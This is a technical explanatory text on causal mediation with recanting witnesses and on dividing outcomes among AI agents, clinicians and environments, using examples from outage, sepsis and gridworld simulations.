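When a recanting witness prevents the data from determining an effect, an analyst can report a range of possible values, add an assumption that narrows the range to one value, or estimate a related quantity that the data do determine. The results can differ widely, as the outage example shows.

In that example, a maintenance script lowers the probability of an error in the configuration file from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent copies any error it finds. In the mixed scenario, the payment service reads the file as it would be without the script, while the agent reads it as it would be with the script. Experiments can only establish that the probability of an outage in this scenario is between 5/6 and 1.

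### Bounds

Without the script, the probability of an outage is 5/6. Changing what the agent reads can only make a difference if the payment service reads a correct file, because a faulty file causes an outage anyway. It does make a difference if the agent then reads a faulty one. In other words, the effect comes entirely from cases in which the script would introduce an error into a correct file. An outage in these cases goes from having probability 1/2, the chance of an unrelated fault, to being certain, so

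$$\text{effect through the agent} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(R_{x^*}=0,\;R_x=1),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the file contains an error, $x$ means with the script and $x^*$ means without it.

No experiment shows how often the script would introduce an error into a correct file, but experiments do show how often each half of the combination occurs. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$\max\big(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\big)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\big(P(A),\,P(B)\big).$$

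The file is correct in one-third of cases without the script and faulty in one-third of cases with it. Both can therefore be true of anywhere from none to one-third of cases, and the effect through the agent lies between 0 and 1/6. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) cites work from 2015 that derived bounds on natural effects for graphs with a recanting witness.

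This range requires the usual conditions about hidden common causes, but no assumption about how the file's two versions are related. It may be enough for a decision. For example, a team that would redesign the agent only if it added more than 0.2 to the probability of an outage doesn't need a more precise estimate. When the comparison starts from runs without the script, the range also rules out that the script prevents outages through the agent.

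Partial knowledge can narrow the range. If a code review shows that the script introduces an error into at most 1% of files, the effect is at most 0.005. But an agent that acts over many steps may have a recanting witness at nearly every step, and the resulting range may be too wide to be useful.

### Noise monotonicity

Triantafyllou and colleagues obtain a single value by assuming noise monotonicity. A variable is noise-monotonic if its values have a fixed order such that, whatever its direct causes are, raising its noise term never moves it down the order:

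$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(pa, u_1) \preceq f(pa, u_2).$$

This means cases keep their rank across treatments. If one patient would do better than another on treatment C because of unrecorded factors, the first would do at least as well as the other on treatment E.

The flipping model violates this assumption because the script makes every correct file faulty and every faulty file correct, so the cases swap ranks. The repairing model satisfies it. Under noise monotonicity, the probability of an outage in the mixed scenario is therefore 5/6, and the effect through the agent is zero.

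Triantafyllou and colleagues give a general formula for such cases. Suppose we want the probability that a variable $V$ would take the value $v^1$ if its direct causes were $pa^1$, the value $v^2$ if they were $pa^2$, and so on, all in the same case. Under noise monotonicity, this is

$$P\Big(\bigwedge_i V_{pa^i}=v^i\Big)=\max\Big(0,\;\min_i P(V\preceq v^i\mid pa^i)-\max_i P(V\prec v^i\mid pa^i)\Big).$$

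We can see why by rescaling the noise so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. Each value of the variable occupies an interval of noise, and the formula measures how much the intervals overlap. A correct file occupies the interval from 0 to 1/3 without the script, and a faulty file occupies the interval from 2/3 to 1 with it. These intervals do not overlap, so the script never introduces an error into a correct file.

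If the file can take only two values, it is enough to make the simpler assumption that the script never introduces an error. Díaz credits Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele with showing in 2014 that natural effects are identifiable if the cause moves the witness in only one direction. An engineer could support this assumption by reading the script and finding that it only deletes invalid lines. Oberst and Sontag's related assumption, counterfactual stability, also implies that a two-valued variable moves in only one direction, but Triantafyllou and colleagues note that counterfactual stability doesn't generally make counterfactuals identifiable.

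#### Abduct, intervene, predict

For a recorded run, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate the agent-specific effect by simulation, in three steps:

- **Abduct.** Draw noise values that are consistent with everything in the record.
- **Intervene.** Using those noise values, simulate the run with the alternative action, then copy the chosen agents' later actions from the simulation into the recorded run.
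- **Predict.** Compute the outcome. Repeat all three steps with many draws, take the average, and subtract the outcome that actually occurred.

The estimate is unbiased if the noise terms are independent, the model reproduces the true probabilities, and every variable is noise-monotonic in the order the analyst assumed.

The same steps work for the maintenance script. Suppose a log shows that the script did not run, the file was correct and there was no outage. The file's noise must then lie between 0 and 1/3. If the script had run, any noise value in this interval would still have given a correct file, so the agent would have copied no error and there would still have been no outage. In the flipping model, the script would instead have introduced an error, the agent would have copied it, and an outage would have been certain. The log is compatible with both models, so the answer depends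 entirely on which one we assume.

#### Getting the order wrong

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much the assumed order matters in an environment called Graph, where they knew the true causal model. Six agents move through layers of nodes by going up, down or straight, and they succeed if they finish evenly spread over three final nodes. The agents share a policy that depends on everyone's position, but each also acts at random, from 5% of the time for the first agent to 30% for the sixth. The researchers built the environment so that actions are noise-monotonic in the order up, down, straight.

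They generated 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions that would each have had at least a 75% chance of success. For each action, they calculated the true effect through each of the 31 combinations of the other five agents and compared it with estimates from deliberately faulty models.

When the assumed rates of random action in the agents' policies were wrong by up to 0.05, the estimates were still fairly accurate, especially for small effects. But assuming the wrong order of actions could cause large errors.

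The exception was the reverse of the true order, which caused relatively little error. This follows from the formula, because reversing an order leaves the overlaps between intervals unchanged. The small remaining error is probably due to using only 100 simulated samples for each effect. Three actions have six possible orders, which form three mirror-image pairs, so four of the five wrong orders give a model that differs from the true one.

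We can't tell from data which order is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, for any choice of orders, there is a noise-monotonic model that reproduces all the observed probabilities. Suppose the configuration file can be correct, misspelt or empty. Without the script, half of all files are correct and half are misspelt. With it, half are misspelt and half are empty. If the order is correct, misspelt, empty, the script misspells the correct files and empties the misspelt ones. If the order is misspelt, correct, empty, the script leaves the misspelt files alone and empties the correct ones. Every trial would give the same results under either order, but the answer to an engineer who asked what the script would have done to a particular misspelt file would depend on the order.

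A file that is only correct or faulty avoids this problem because its two possible orders are the reverse of each other. Blood pressure has a natural order, but a language model's action may be a whole paragraph or a piece of code, which has no obvious order. An analyst can repeat the calculation under several orders, as the researchers did for sepsis, but similar results don't show that noise monotonicity holds.

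### Interventional effects

Instead of adding an assumption about the witness, we can estimate a different quantity, called an interventional effect, that doesn't require pairing the witness's two values. To define it, we replace the mediator's value in each case with a random draw from the values it takes across all cases with the same background. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed the most widely used version in 2014, according to *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022).

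Let $G_x$ be a random draw from the distribution of the agent's action with the script, and $G_{x^*}$ a draw from its distribution without the script. Starting from runs without the script, the interventional indirect effect is

$$E[Y_{x^*,G_x}] - E[Y_{x^*,G_{x^*}}].$$

If there are no background variables or hidden common causes, the first term is

$$E[Y_{x^*,G_x}]=\sum_{r,\,d}E[Y\mid x^*,r,d]\;P(r\mid x^*)\;P(d\mid x).$$

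The formula uses the witness's distribution only under $x^*$, so ordinary data can supply every factor.

In the outage example, the payment service reads the actual file, which is correct in one-third of cases. The agent ignores the file and makes an error at random in one-third of cases, so it makes none in two-thirds. An outage fails to occur only if the file is correct, the agent makes no error and there is no unrelated fault. The probability of an outage is therefore

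$$1-\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{8}{9}.$$

This lies within the range from 5/6 to 1. The baseline also uses a random draw. If the agent makes an error at random in two-thirds of cases, the probability of an outage is 17/18, so the interventional effect is 8/9 − 17/18 = −1/18, rather than 8/9 − 5/6.

So the interventional effect is negative, although the natural indirect effect can't be below zero in any model that fits the experiments. The random draws cause the difference. The real agent makes an error only when the file contains one, so without the script it never causes an outage that the file would not have caused anyway. An agent that makes errors at random sometimes adds one when the file is correct, so reducing their frequency prevents some outages.

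An engineer could still test the figure of −1/18. It compares two artificial agents that make errors at random, one as often as the real agent does with the script and the other as often as the real agent does without it. The figure would be useful to someone planning to replace the agent with a component that ignores the file, but it doesn't show how the existing agent transmits the script's effect.

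#### Miles's objection

Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero if the cause doesn't affect anyone's outcome through the mediator. He calls this the sharp null criterion. He also proposes a monotonicity criterion, which requires that if all the individual effects have the same sign, the measure has that sign too. Natural indirect effects meet both criteria. Miles proves that interventional effects can violate both when there is a recanting witness.

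The interventional effect can be positive even when the script never causes an outage through the agent. In a simple example, half the servers are old and half are new. On old servers, the agent makes an error if and only if the script has run, but the servers ignore the setting the agent writes. On new servers, an error by the agent would always cause an outage, but the agent never makes one. The script therefore never causes an outage through the agent, although the agent makes errors on half of all servers with the script and on none without it. If the agent's action on each server were instead drawn at random from its actions across all servers with the script, half of the new servers would get an error, causing outages on a quarter of all servers. Drawing from its actions without the script would produce no errors, so the interventional effect is 1/4.

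If the record showed each server's type, we could draw the agent's action from servers of the same type, and the effect would be zero. We can't do this in Miles's counterexample, because the two groups differ in the noise term of a witness that the cause alters. In that example, the interventional effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4. Miles also shows that drawing the mediator separately for each value of the witness fails to meet the criteria.

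VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of counterexample in 2017 and argued that it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", where the people whose mediator responds to the cause do not overlap with those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Some overlap seems likely in most applications, but Miles answers that an analyst who relies on it should state it as an assumption. He also proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even when some overlap is guaranteed. Under most of the assumptions he considers that would fully fix this problem, the natural effect is also identifiable, so there is little reason to use the interventional effect instead.

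Effects defined by splitting the cause into components have a similar weakness. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) finds that they can be non-zero when nothing passes through the mediator, unless stronger assumptions hold.

Applied researchers still use interventional effects because the alternatives are unattractive. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses them because the exposure it studies alters a common cause of the microbiome and the outcome. Such results can be useful despite Miles's objection, but a nonzero interventional effect is not enough to show that a mechanism exists.

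### Recanting twins

Díaz's approach also uses random draws, but it draws the witness instead of the mediator. It builds on the idea of changing the information that travels along an arrow without changing the variable at its source. He models this on the audit study, in which researchers might send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They change what the employer reads about the applicant's race without changing anyone's race.

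The random draw that stands in for the witness is called its recanting twin. In the outage example, let $T_{x^*}$ be the state of a file drawn at random from cases without the script. The payment service reads this twin, while the agent reads the actual file, first with the script and then without it. Writing the file read by the payment service first and the file read by the agent second, the effect through the agent is

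$$E[Y(T_{x^*},R_x)]-E[Y(T_{x^*},R_{x^*})]=\tfrac{8}{9}-\tfrac{17}{18}=-\tfrac{1}{18}.$$

The result is the same as for the interventional effect because this agent copies the file, so it doesn't matter which of the two readers gets the random draw. In general, the two methods differ. Díaz proves that a twin effect is zero when the cause has no influence along the path for anyone, so it meets a version of the criterion that interventional effects fail. It also has the right sign if the influence along the path has the same direction for everyone.

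An earlier proposal, *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, runs a second copy of the system with fresh noise and sends the new value of the cause only along the chosen path. This also gives 8/9 for the mixed scenario. Díaz's method uses different random draws for different paths, which lets him prove that each effect is zero when its path carries no influence.

The twin effects of the separate paths do not generally add up to the total effect, so Díaz adds a remainder to make up the difference. The remainder is zero if the variable is not actually a recanting witness. In the outage example, the effect is −1/9 through the payment service and −1/18 through the agent. These sum to the total effect of −1/6, so the remainder happens to be zero. The twin effect through the agent still differs from its natural counterpart, which cannot be negative.

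Díaz calls his measures descriptive. They quantify how strongly a mechanism depends on a cause, and don't have to correspond to an action anyone could take. With software, though, an engineer could give one program a randomly chosen file while the other reads the real one. If the engineer can instead supply both versions of the same file, the random draw is unnecessary.

#### Do twin effects track natural effects?

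The July 2026 analysis *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* compares the two. They are equal if the outcome follows a linear model in which the witness and the mediator do not interact. They can also be equal when the witness and the mediator interact, if the whole system is linear and the cause changes the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background. Neither condition holds in the outage example, where an error by the agent matters only if the file is correct.

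For binary outcomes, the analysis gives an upper limit on the difference between a twin effect and the corresponding natural effect, which analysts can calculate from data. It also includes a check that compares the sum of the twin effects with the combined natural effect of the two paths through the witness, which can also be calculated from data. If the two totals differ, at least one twin effect differs from its natural effect. The outage example passes this check because both totals are −1/6, even though the twin effect through the agent is at least 1/18 too low.

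The researchers then simulated systems in which the cause could affect different individuals in opposite directions. They tried 320 combinations of settings in each scenario, varying the correlation between the witness's values with and without the cause, among other things. For the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the table gives the share of these combinations in which twin and natural effects disagreed.

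| Witness | Outcome | Ranking of the four paths | Sign, path through the witness alone | Sign, path through the witness and the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall range of 15% to 56% for ranking, which doesn't match the 59.7% in its results. On either set of figures, a team using twin effects to decide which of several components to repair first would often choose differently from a team that knew the natural effects. Disagreements about sign were less serious in the scenario with a binary witness and outcome, where the two effects typically differed by less than 0.05.

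The researchers did not base the settings on a real application, so these percentages don't estimate how often the methods would disagree in practice. Both kinds of disagreement became more common as the correlation between the witness's two values became more negative. In the flipping model this correlation is −1, because the script reverses the state of every file, and the natural effect (+1/6) and the twin effect have opposite signs. No experiment can measure this correlation, and the size of Díaz's remainder didn't predict disagreement.

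### When nobody has recorded the witness

All of these methods need data on the witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) show in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* how to use two proxies in place of that data. Proxies are recorded variables that reflect the hidden witness. Their method estimates only the effect along the path from the cause to the mediator that doesn't pass through the witness.

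In the earlier chatbot example, an unhelpful first answer annoys a user. That answer can change the later answers through the user's mood, and also directly, because it stays in the conversation that the chatbot reads. Wu and colleagues' method could estimate how much the first answer affects cancellations by directly changing the later answers, while the user's mood stays as it would have been after a helpful first answer. Mood has only one value here, so the conflict does not arise. If the record included the user's mood, the analyst could calculate this effect without proxies.

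The two proxies must meet different conditions. The first, $Z$, could be a rating that the user gives right after the first answer. That answer may affect the rating directly, but once we know the answer and the user's mood, the rating must not help us predict the later answers or the cancellation, so the chatbot must not receive it. The second proxy, $W$, could be a mood score that a separate app records at the same moment. The first answer may affect this score only through mood.

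Let $x$ be an unhelpful first answer, $x^*$ a helpful one, $D$ the later answers and $Y$ cancellation. Leaving out background variables, one version of the method looks for functions $h_0$ and $h_1$ that satisfy

$$E[Y\mid Z,D,x^*]=E[h_0(W,D)\mid Z,D,x^*],$$
$$E[h_0(W,D)\mid Z,x]=E[h_1(W)\mid Z,x].$$

The first function uses the mood score to reproduce how cancellations depend on mood and the later answers. The second averages this over the later answers that follow an unhelpful first answer. Averaging $h_1(W)$ over users who received a helpful first answer gives the cancellation rate in the mixed scenario. Subtracting the ordinary cancellation rate after a helpful first answer gives the effect.

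This is a genuine path-specific effect. Wu and colleagues emphasise that each person's hidden witness has the same value wherever it appears, instead of being drawn independently each time. Their method still requires independence across worlds, and the proxies must contain enough information about the witness. If mood has five levels, for example, each proxy needs at least five. Analysts can't check the proxies against the witness, because they have no record of it.

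The method can't determine the disputed effect in the outage example. The script affects the agent only through the file, which is the recanting witness, so the effect along a path that avoids the file is zero. The disputed effect, which lies between 0 and 1/6, runs through the file.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Quantity estimated | Effect through the agent in the outage example | Main weakness |
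|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | No hidden common causes | Range for the natural effect | 0 to 1/6 | The range may be too wide to use |
| Noise monotonicity | Cases keep their rank in a known order | Natural effect | 0 | Data cannot verify the order |
| Interventional effect | No hidden common causes | Effect of changing a randomly drawn action | −1/18 | Can be non-zero when nothing passes through the agent |
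| Recanting twins | Independent noise | Effect when one path carries a randomly drawn witness | −1/18 | Sign and ranking can differ from those of natural effects |
| Proximal method | Two suitable proxies and independence across worlds | Effect along the path that avoids the witness | 0, as there is no such path | Cannot measure effects that run through the witness |

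## Dividing an outcome between agents and environment

An analyst whose model determines every counterfactual, such as an engineer with a full simulator, can try to divide the total effect of an action among the agents and the environment. The effects through each agent, calculated separately, need not add up to the total. In the earlier two-round example with treatments C and E, they added up to 1.2, although the total effect was 0.9. In 2025, Triantafyllou and colleagues published a method whose parts add up to the total effect. It first separates the effect through all later actions from the effect through the environment, then divides each of these further.

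### Later actions and the environment

Suppose an agent took action $a^*$ and we want to know the effect of taking $a$ instead. Let $Y(s,r)$ be the outcome if the environment receives action $s$ but all agents later act as they would have after action $r$. The actual outcome is $Y(a^*,a^*)$, and the total counterfactual effect is $E[Y(a,a)]-Y(a^*,a^*)$, averaged over the noise values that fit the record. Two other effects change only one of the two arguments:

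- The total agent-specific effect, $E[Y(a^*,a)]-Y(a^*,a^*)$, changes only the later actions.
- The state-specific effect, $E[Y(a,a^*)]-Y(a^*,a^*)$, changes only what the environment receives.

In the two-round example, these two effects add up to the total effect only because vasopressors are equally useful after either treatment. With the clinician who takes over when blood pressure falls, the agents' effect is 0.6 (C and then vasopressors), the state-specific effect is 0.3 (E and then C), and the total is 0.9. If the benefits of E and vasopressors overlapped, so that a patient who received both survived with probability 0.7, the two effects would still add up to 0.9, but the total effect would be only 0.7.

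The solution is to measure the environment's part from the other end. The reverse state-specific effect starts in the world with the new action, changes what the environment receives back to $a^*$, and leaves the later actions as they are. The theorem then follows from adding and subtracting $E[Y(a^*,a)]$:

$$E[Y(a,a)]-Y(a^*,a^*)=\underbrace{\big(E[Y(a^*,a)]-Y(a^*,a^*)\big)}_{\text{total agent-specific effect}}-\underbrace{\big(E[Y(a^*,a)]-E[Y(a,a)]\big)}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}.$$

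In the modified example, this gives 0.6 − (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.7.

As with Pearl's identity, we could also take a second route, measuring the environment's part first, which gives 0.3, and assigning the remaining 0.4 to the agents. The agents' part of the same 0.7 is therefore either 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the route. Triantafyllou and colleagues take the first route, so their figures for agents measure the effect that different later behaviour would have had if the original action had still reached the environment.

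Simple addition can fail much more badly. In the gridworld described earlier, a language model (the planner) directs two other agents (the actors). Some cells have a random penalty, which is much smaller if an actor's object matches the cell's colour. In the recorded run, the second actor carried a pink object through four pink cells and lost 25 points in each. When the researchers forced it to take a green object instead, its route went through four green cells.

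| Object and route | What changes | Points lost per coloured cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pink object, pink cells | Nothing | 25 |
| Pink object, green cells | Later actions only | 30 to 50 |
| Green object, pink cells | State only | 30 to 70 |
| Green object, green cells | Both | 5 to 15 |

Either change alone makes the run worse, so their separate effects add up to a loss, but both together make it better. In one sampled run with the green object, the total reward rose from 183.2 to 199.0, even though a green delivery is worth 30 points less than a pink one.

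The method's main medical example is the failed sepsis treatment, which would have had a 0.82 chance of success under a different action. At step 10 of the simulation, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and mechanical ventilation. The alternative was to override it and give vasopressors instead of ventilation. If the patient had still received ventilation, but the AI and the clinician had later acted as they would have after the override, the chance of success would have been 0.374. This is the agents' part, 45.6% of the total. The remaining 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the override's effect on the patient's state.

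### Sharing the agents' part

To divide the agents' part, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. We let the agents respond to the new action one at a time, record how much each adds to the effect, and average over all possible orders. With two agents, the clinician's share is

$$\phi_{\text{clinician}}=\tfrac12\,ASE^{\{\text{clinician}\}}+\tfrac12\big(ASE^{\{\text{clinician, AI}\}}-ASE^{\{\text{AI}\}}\big).$$

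In the two-round example, either agent could have provided the vasopressors, so the effect is 0.6 whether it passes through the clinician alone, the AI alone or both. The clinician adds 0.6 when responding first and nothing when responding second, so the clinician's share is the average, 0.3. The AI's share is also 0.3. With the environment's 0.3, the shares add up to the original total of 0.9.

The argument for this rule rests on four axioms:

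- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total agent-specific effect.
- **Invariance.** An agent that adds nothing to any group of other agents gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two agents that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Contribution monotonicity.** An agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and can't fall if all those amounts stay the same or rise.

H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

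Two cases with the same shares can still differ in ways that matter in practice. Suppose the vasopressors required both a new recommendation from the AI and a signature that the clinician would give only after E. The effect through either agent alone would be zero, and the effect through both would be 0.6. Each agent would again get a share of 0.3. But if one agent failed to respond, the patient would lose the whole benefit in this case and none in the original one. Anyone deciding which agent needs a backup should therefore look at the separate effects as well as the shares.

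In the 8,728 sepsis alternatives that Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed, the sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, but the Shapley value's efficiency property guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the shares are right. In the case with the override at step 10, the AI's later recommendations got the larger share of the 0.374. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame, which leaves out that share.

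The calculation requires much more computation with many agents, because the number of groups doubles with each added agent. Sampling only some of the groups can reduce the computation. Each counterfactual run also requires querying every agent for its action in each new state. In the gridworld, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to simulate a run.

### The planner's zero

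In the gridworld, the calculation assigned all of the agents' part to the second actor and none to the planner, even though the planner had changed its delivery instruction. The calculation copies the actors' movements from one of the two worlds, and once those movements are fixed, a different instruction can't change the outcome.

This is the right answer if we want to know whose movements gained or lost points, but it is a poor guide to whether the planner's response mattered. If the planner had kept sending the second actor to the pink delivery point, an obedient actor would have carried the green object through the pink cells at the full penalty and received no reward for delivering it there. To measure the effect of the planner's response, we could hold its later instructions at their original values, let the actors respond to them, and compare the result with a run in which the planner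 responds too.

In a second experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed the planner's own action, making it tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as when they had forced the actor's choice, and all of it ran through the second actor's later actions. So the planner's instruction had a substantial effect, although the planner had no share as a mediator.

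The planner's zero share also depends on how the model represents the actors' actions. In the sepsis simulation, the AI never treats the patient directly either, but it gets a positive share because the model represents the clinician's action as accepting the recommendation. If the gridworld model represented an actor's action as "follow the instruction" instead of "move left", a new instruction would change where the actor went, and the planner could get a share.

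### Sharing the environment's part

The method assigns a share of the environment's part to the state at each step. It adapts a measure from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of three trains. A delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it adds to the one passed on from A. Eliminating B's delay altogether would measure something different, because it would also remove the delay that started with A.

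To isolate what each variable adds, Janzing and colleagues write the outcome as a function of all the noise terms in the model. A variable's contribution is how much learning its noise term reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This corresponds to an intervention that redraws the noise but leaves the variable's normal dependence on its causes intact.

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this to the difference between the two outcomes in the reverse state-specific effect. Let $V_k$ be the average variance that remains in this difference once we know the noise up to and including step $k$, and let $V_0$ be the variance before we know any noise beyond what the record reveals. The share of the state at step $k$ is

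$$\frac{V_{k-1}-V_k}{V_0}\times\text{effect through the environment}.$$

For example, suppose the effect through the environment is 0.4 and the variance is 0.10. If learning the noise at the first step lowers the variance to 0.09, at the second to 0.08 and at the third to zero, the three states get 0.04, 0.04 and 0.32 of the effect. In the sepsis case, knowing the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the override, removed nearly all of the uncertainty. Across 437 alternative actions, a few states usually accounted for most of the effect through the environment.

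These shares show when the size of the effect became certain, which may not be when most of the effect occurred. If a drug is certain to damage the kidneys on the first day and has a random further effect on the third, the third day gets the whole share. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so every state gets zero and the environment's part remains undivided. The noise at each step also includes randomness in the agents' choices at that step, so a "state" share can partly reflect the agents' behaviour.

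Janzing and colleagues themselves argue that different measures of influence are valid for different questions. They imagine three authors who write a document in turn, each adding a section. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section that author wrote. But the last author had the most influence in the usual sense, which is how much an intervention could change, because that author could have corrected all three sections. The intrinsic measure also depends on which earlier causes the model includes. If the model leaves out train A, the delay that train B inherited from it is counted as B's own contribution.

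### When effects cancel

With a good thermostat, outdoor temperature has almost no total effect on indoor temperature. The total effect is small because the thermostat, which is the agent here, responds strongly and so makes a large contribution.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, analyses control systems of this kind. Let $P$ be the room temperature, $R$ the temperature on the dial, $O$ the heater's contribution and $D$ the influence of the weather. A simple controller follows

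$$\frac{dO}{dt}=k(R-P),\qquad P=O+D.$$

The heater's output keeps changing until the room reaches the set temperature. In a simulation of these equations, the controlled variable varied about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance. The correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999, but between the disturbance and the controlled variable it was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero. The controller senses only the disturbance's effect on the controlled variable.

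Suppose cold weather would lower the room temperature by 10 degrees if the heater did not respond, and the heater offsets 9.5 of those degrees. The total effect is −0.5, the sum of a direct effect of −10 and an effect of +9.5 through the thermostat. As a share of the total, the thermostat's effect is 9.5 / −0.5, or −1,900%, and the weather's direct effect is 2,000%. These percentages grow in magnitude as the thermostat gets better, and they are undefined for a perfect one. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the floodgate agent, whose effect of −0.35 in a storm is −138% of the total effect of 0.253.

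Searching for large total effects, or for correlations between disturbances and outcomes, will therefore tend to miss the agents that control their environment best. In Kennaway's test, we disturb a variable and check whether it moves much less than we would expect from its physical surroundings. If it does, something is probably controlling it, and we can then look for another variable that changes to oppose the disturbance. The effect of a disturbance also depends on what the controller senses. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat reacts to its own temperature.

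In software agents, a step can support an outcome directly while causing a later step to oppose it. A retrieved document might favour approving a loan, for example, but also lead a checking step to raise a flag. Mahale works through a simple case in which a retrieval step returns $a=0$ or $a=1$ with equal probability, and a later tool call $d$ copies that value 90% of the time. The outcome is

$$y=0.2a-0.8d.$$

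In the recorded run, both values were 1, so $y$ was −0.6. If we redraw the retrieval but keep the random draw that made the tool call copy it, both values become 0 half of the time, which makes $y$ 0. The average $y$ is then −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30. If the tool call instead stays at 1 while the retrieval varies, the average $y$ is −0.7 and the direct effect is −0.10. The effect through the tool call is the difference between the total and direct effects, +0.40, which is 0.40 / 0.30, or 4/3, of the total.

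A step that worked only through later steps would have a share of 1. Ranking steps by share would place the retrieval above such a step, because the retrieval's direct and indirect effects oppose each other and its share is 4/3. Mahale had planned to use this ranking but noticed the problem before collecting data. The amended rule reports a share only if the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. Otherwise the share is undefined, and the analyst must report how many steps were excluded. Rounding 4/3 down to 1 would hide the opposing effects. The share is also undefined for steps with a total effect close to zero.

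The direct and indirect effects can also cancel exactly. In another version of Mahale's example, the retrieval and the tool call both raise the outcome, with equal weights of 0.5. On about one run in ten, the tool call returns the opposite of the retrieved value. Changing the retrieval on such a run, with the same random draws, moves the two terms by equal amounts in opposite directions. The direct effect has a size of 0.25, but the total effect is zero, and replaying the run more times would not change that.

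Researchers in other fields have met these problems. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. The review advises against reporting it when the direct and indirect effects oppose each other, when the sample has fewer than 500 participants, or when the effects are too small to matter. The statistical package *manymome* calculates the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

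The percentages in the sepsis case pass this test because both parts are positive. In the gridworld, the agents' part is negative and the total is positive, so only the effects themselves, measured in points, have a clear meaning.

### Skill and luck

Another way to divide an outcome is to ask how far each choice and each random event moved it from what we would have expected. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who buy lottery tickets. Only one wins, but the winning numbers were no better a choice than any others, so the difference in their outcomes is luck.

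Their method uses two standard quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $V(s)$ is the average return, or total reward, from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows a given policy. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better or worse that average becomes if the agent takes action $a$ first. Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as an imaginary second agent that chooses the next state, and give it an advantage $B$ of its own, equal to the value of the state that occurred minus the average value of the states that could have occurred. With later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the return $G$ of any run is

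$$G=V(s_0)+\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\gamma B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck}}\big).$$

Suppose a doctor chooses equally often between two treatments with survival rates of 80% and 40%, so the average is 60%. The doctor chooses the better one and the patient dies. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the outcome is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0, where 0.6 is the average, +0.2 is the contribution of the choice, and −0.8 is the contribution of luck.

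The parts always add up to the outcome. Calculating them requires only averages over possible futures, so there is no need to pair one patient's outcomes under two treatments. Pan and Schölkopf designed the method to help agents learn from runs produced by other policies. In tests on five simple video games, accounting for luck improved learning in the games with random events and made no difference in the others.

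But "skill" here is relative to the policy that defines the averages. A doctor who always chose the better treatment would have an average of 0.8 and a skill of zero in every case. To compare doctors, we would need the same reference policy for all of them, which the formula allows.

The method also doesn't measure how much of a circumstance's effect runs through an agent's response. When a cold spell begins, the value of the new state already includes the thermostat's expected response, so the cold spell counts as almost no bad luck. The response then counts as almost no skill, because it is what the policy always does. The thermostat's contribution of 9.5 degrees therefore appears in neither term. Skill and luck show whether a run went better than expected because of unusual choices or unusual events. The effect of the usual response is what a path-specific effect measures.

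*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the formula to agents that can't see the full state by replacing the state with the agent's observation history. Learning an unwelcome fact then counts as bad luck. For example, if a test reveals an allergy that a patient has always had, the expected return falls even though the patient hasn't changed.

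### Responsibility as information

When a person works with an automated system, we may also want to know how much of what they jointly do is unpredictable from the system alone. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If $Z$ is the action that the person and the system jointly carry out and $M$ stands for everything the system observes, calculates and selects, the person's responsibility is

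$$Resp(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid M)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the system did. The ratio is 0 if the system's behaviour fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it. For example, suppose a system recommends action in half of all cases and the operator follows each kind of recommendation 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the operator's responsibility is 47%.

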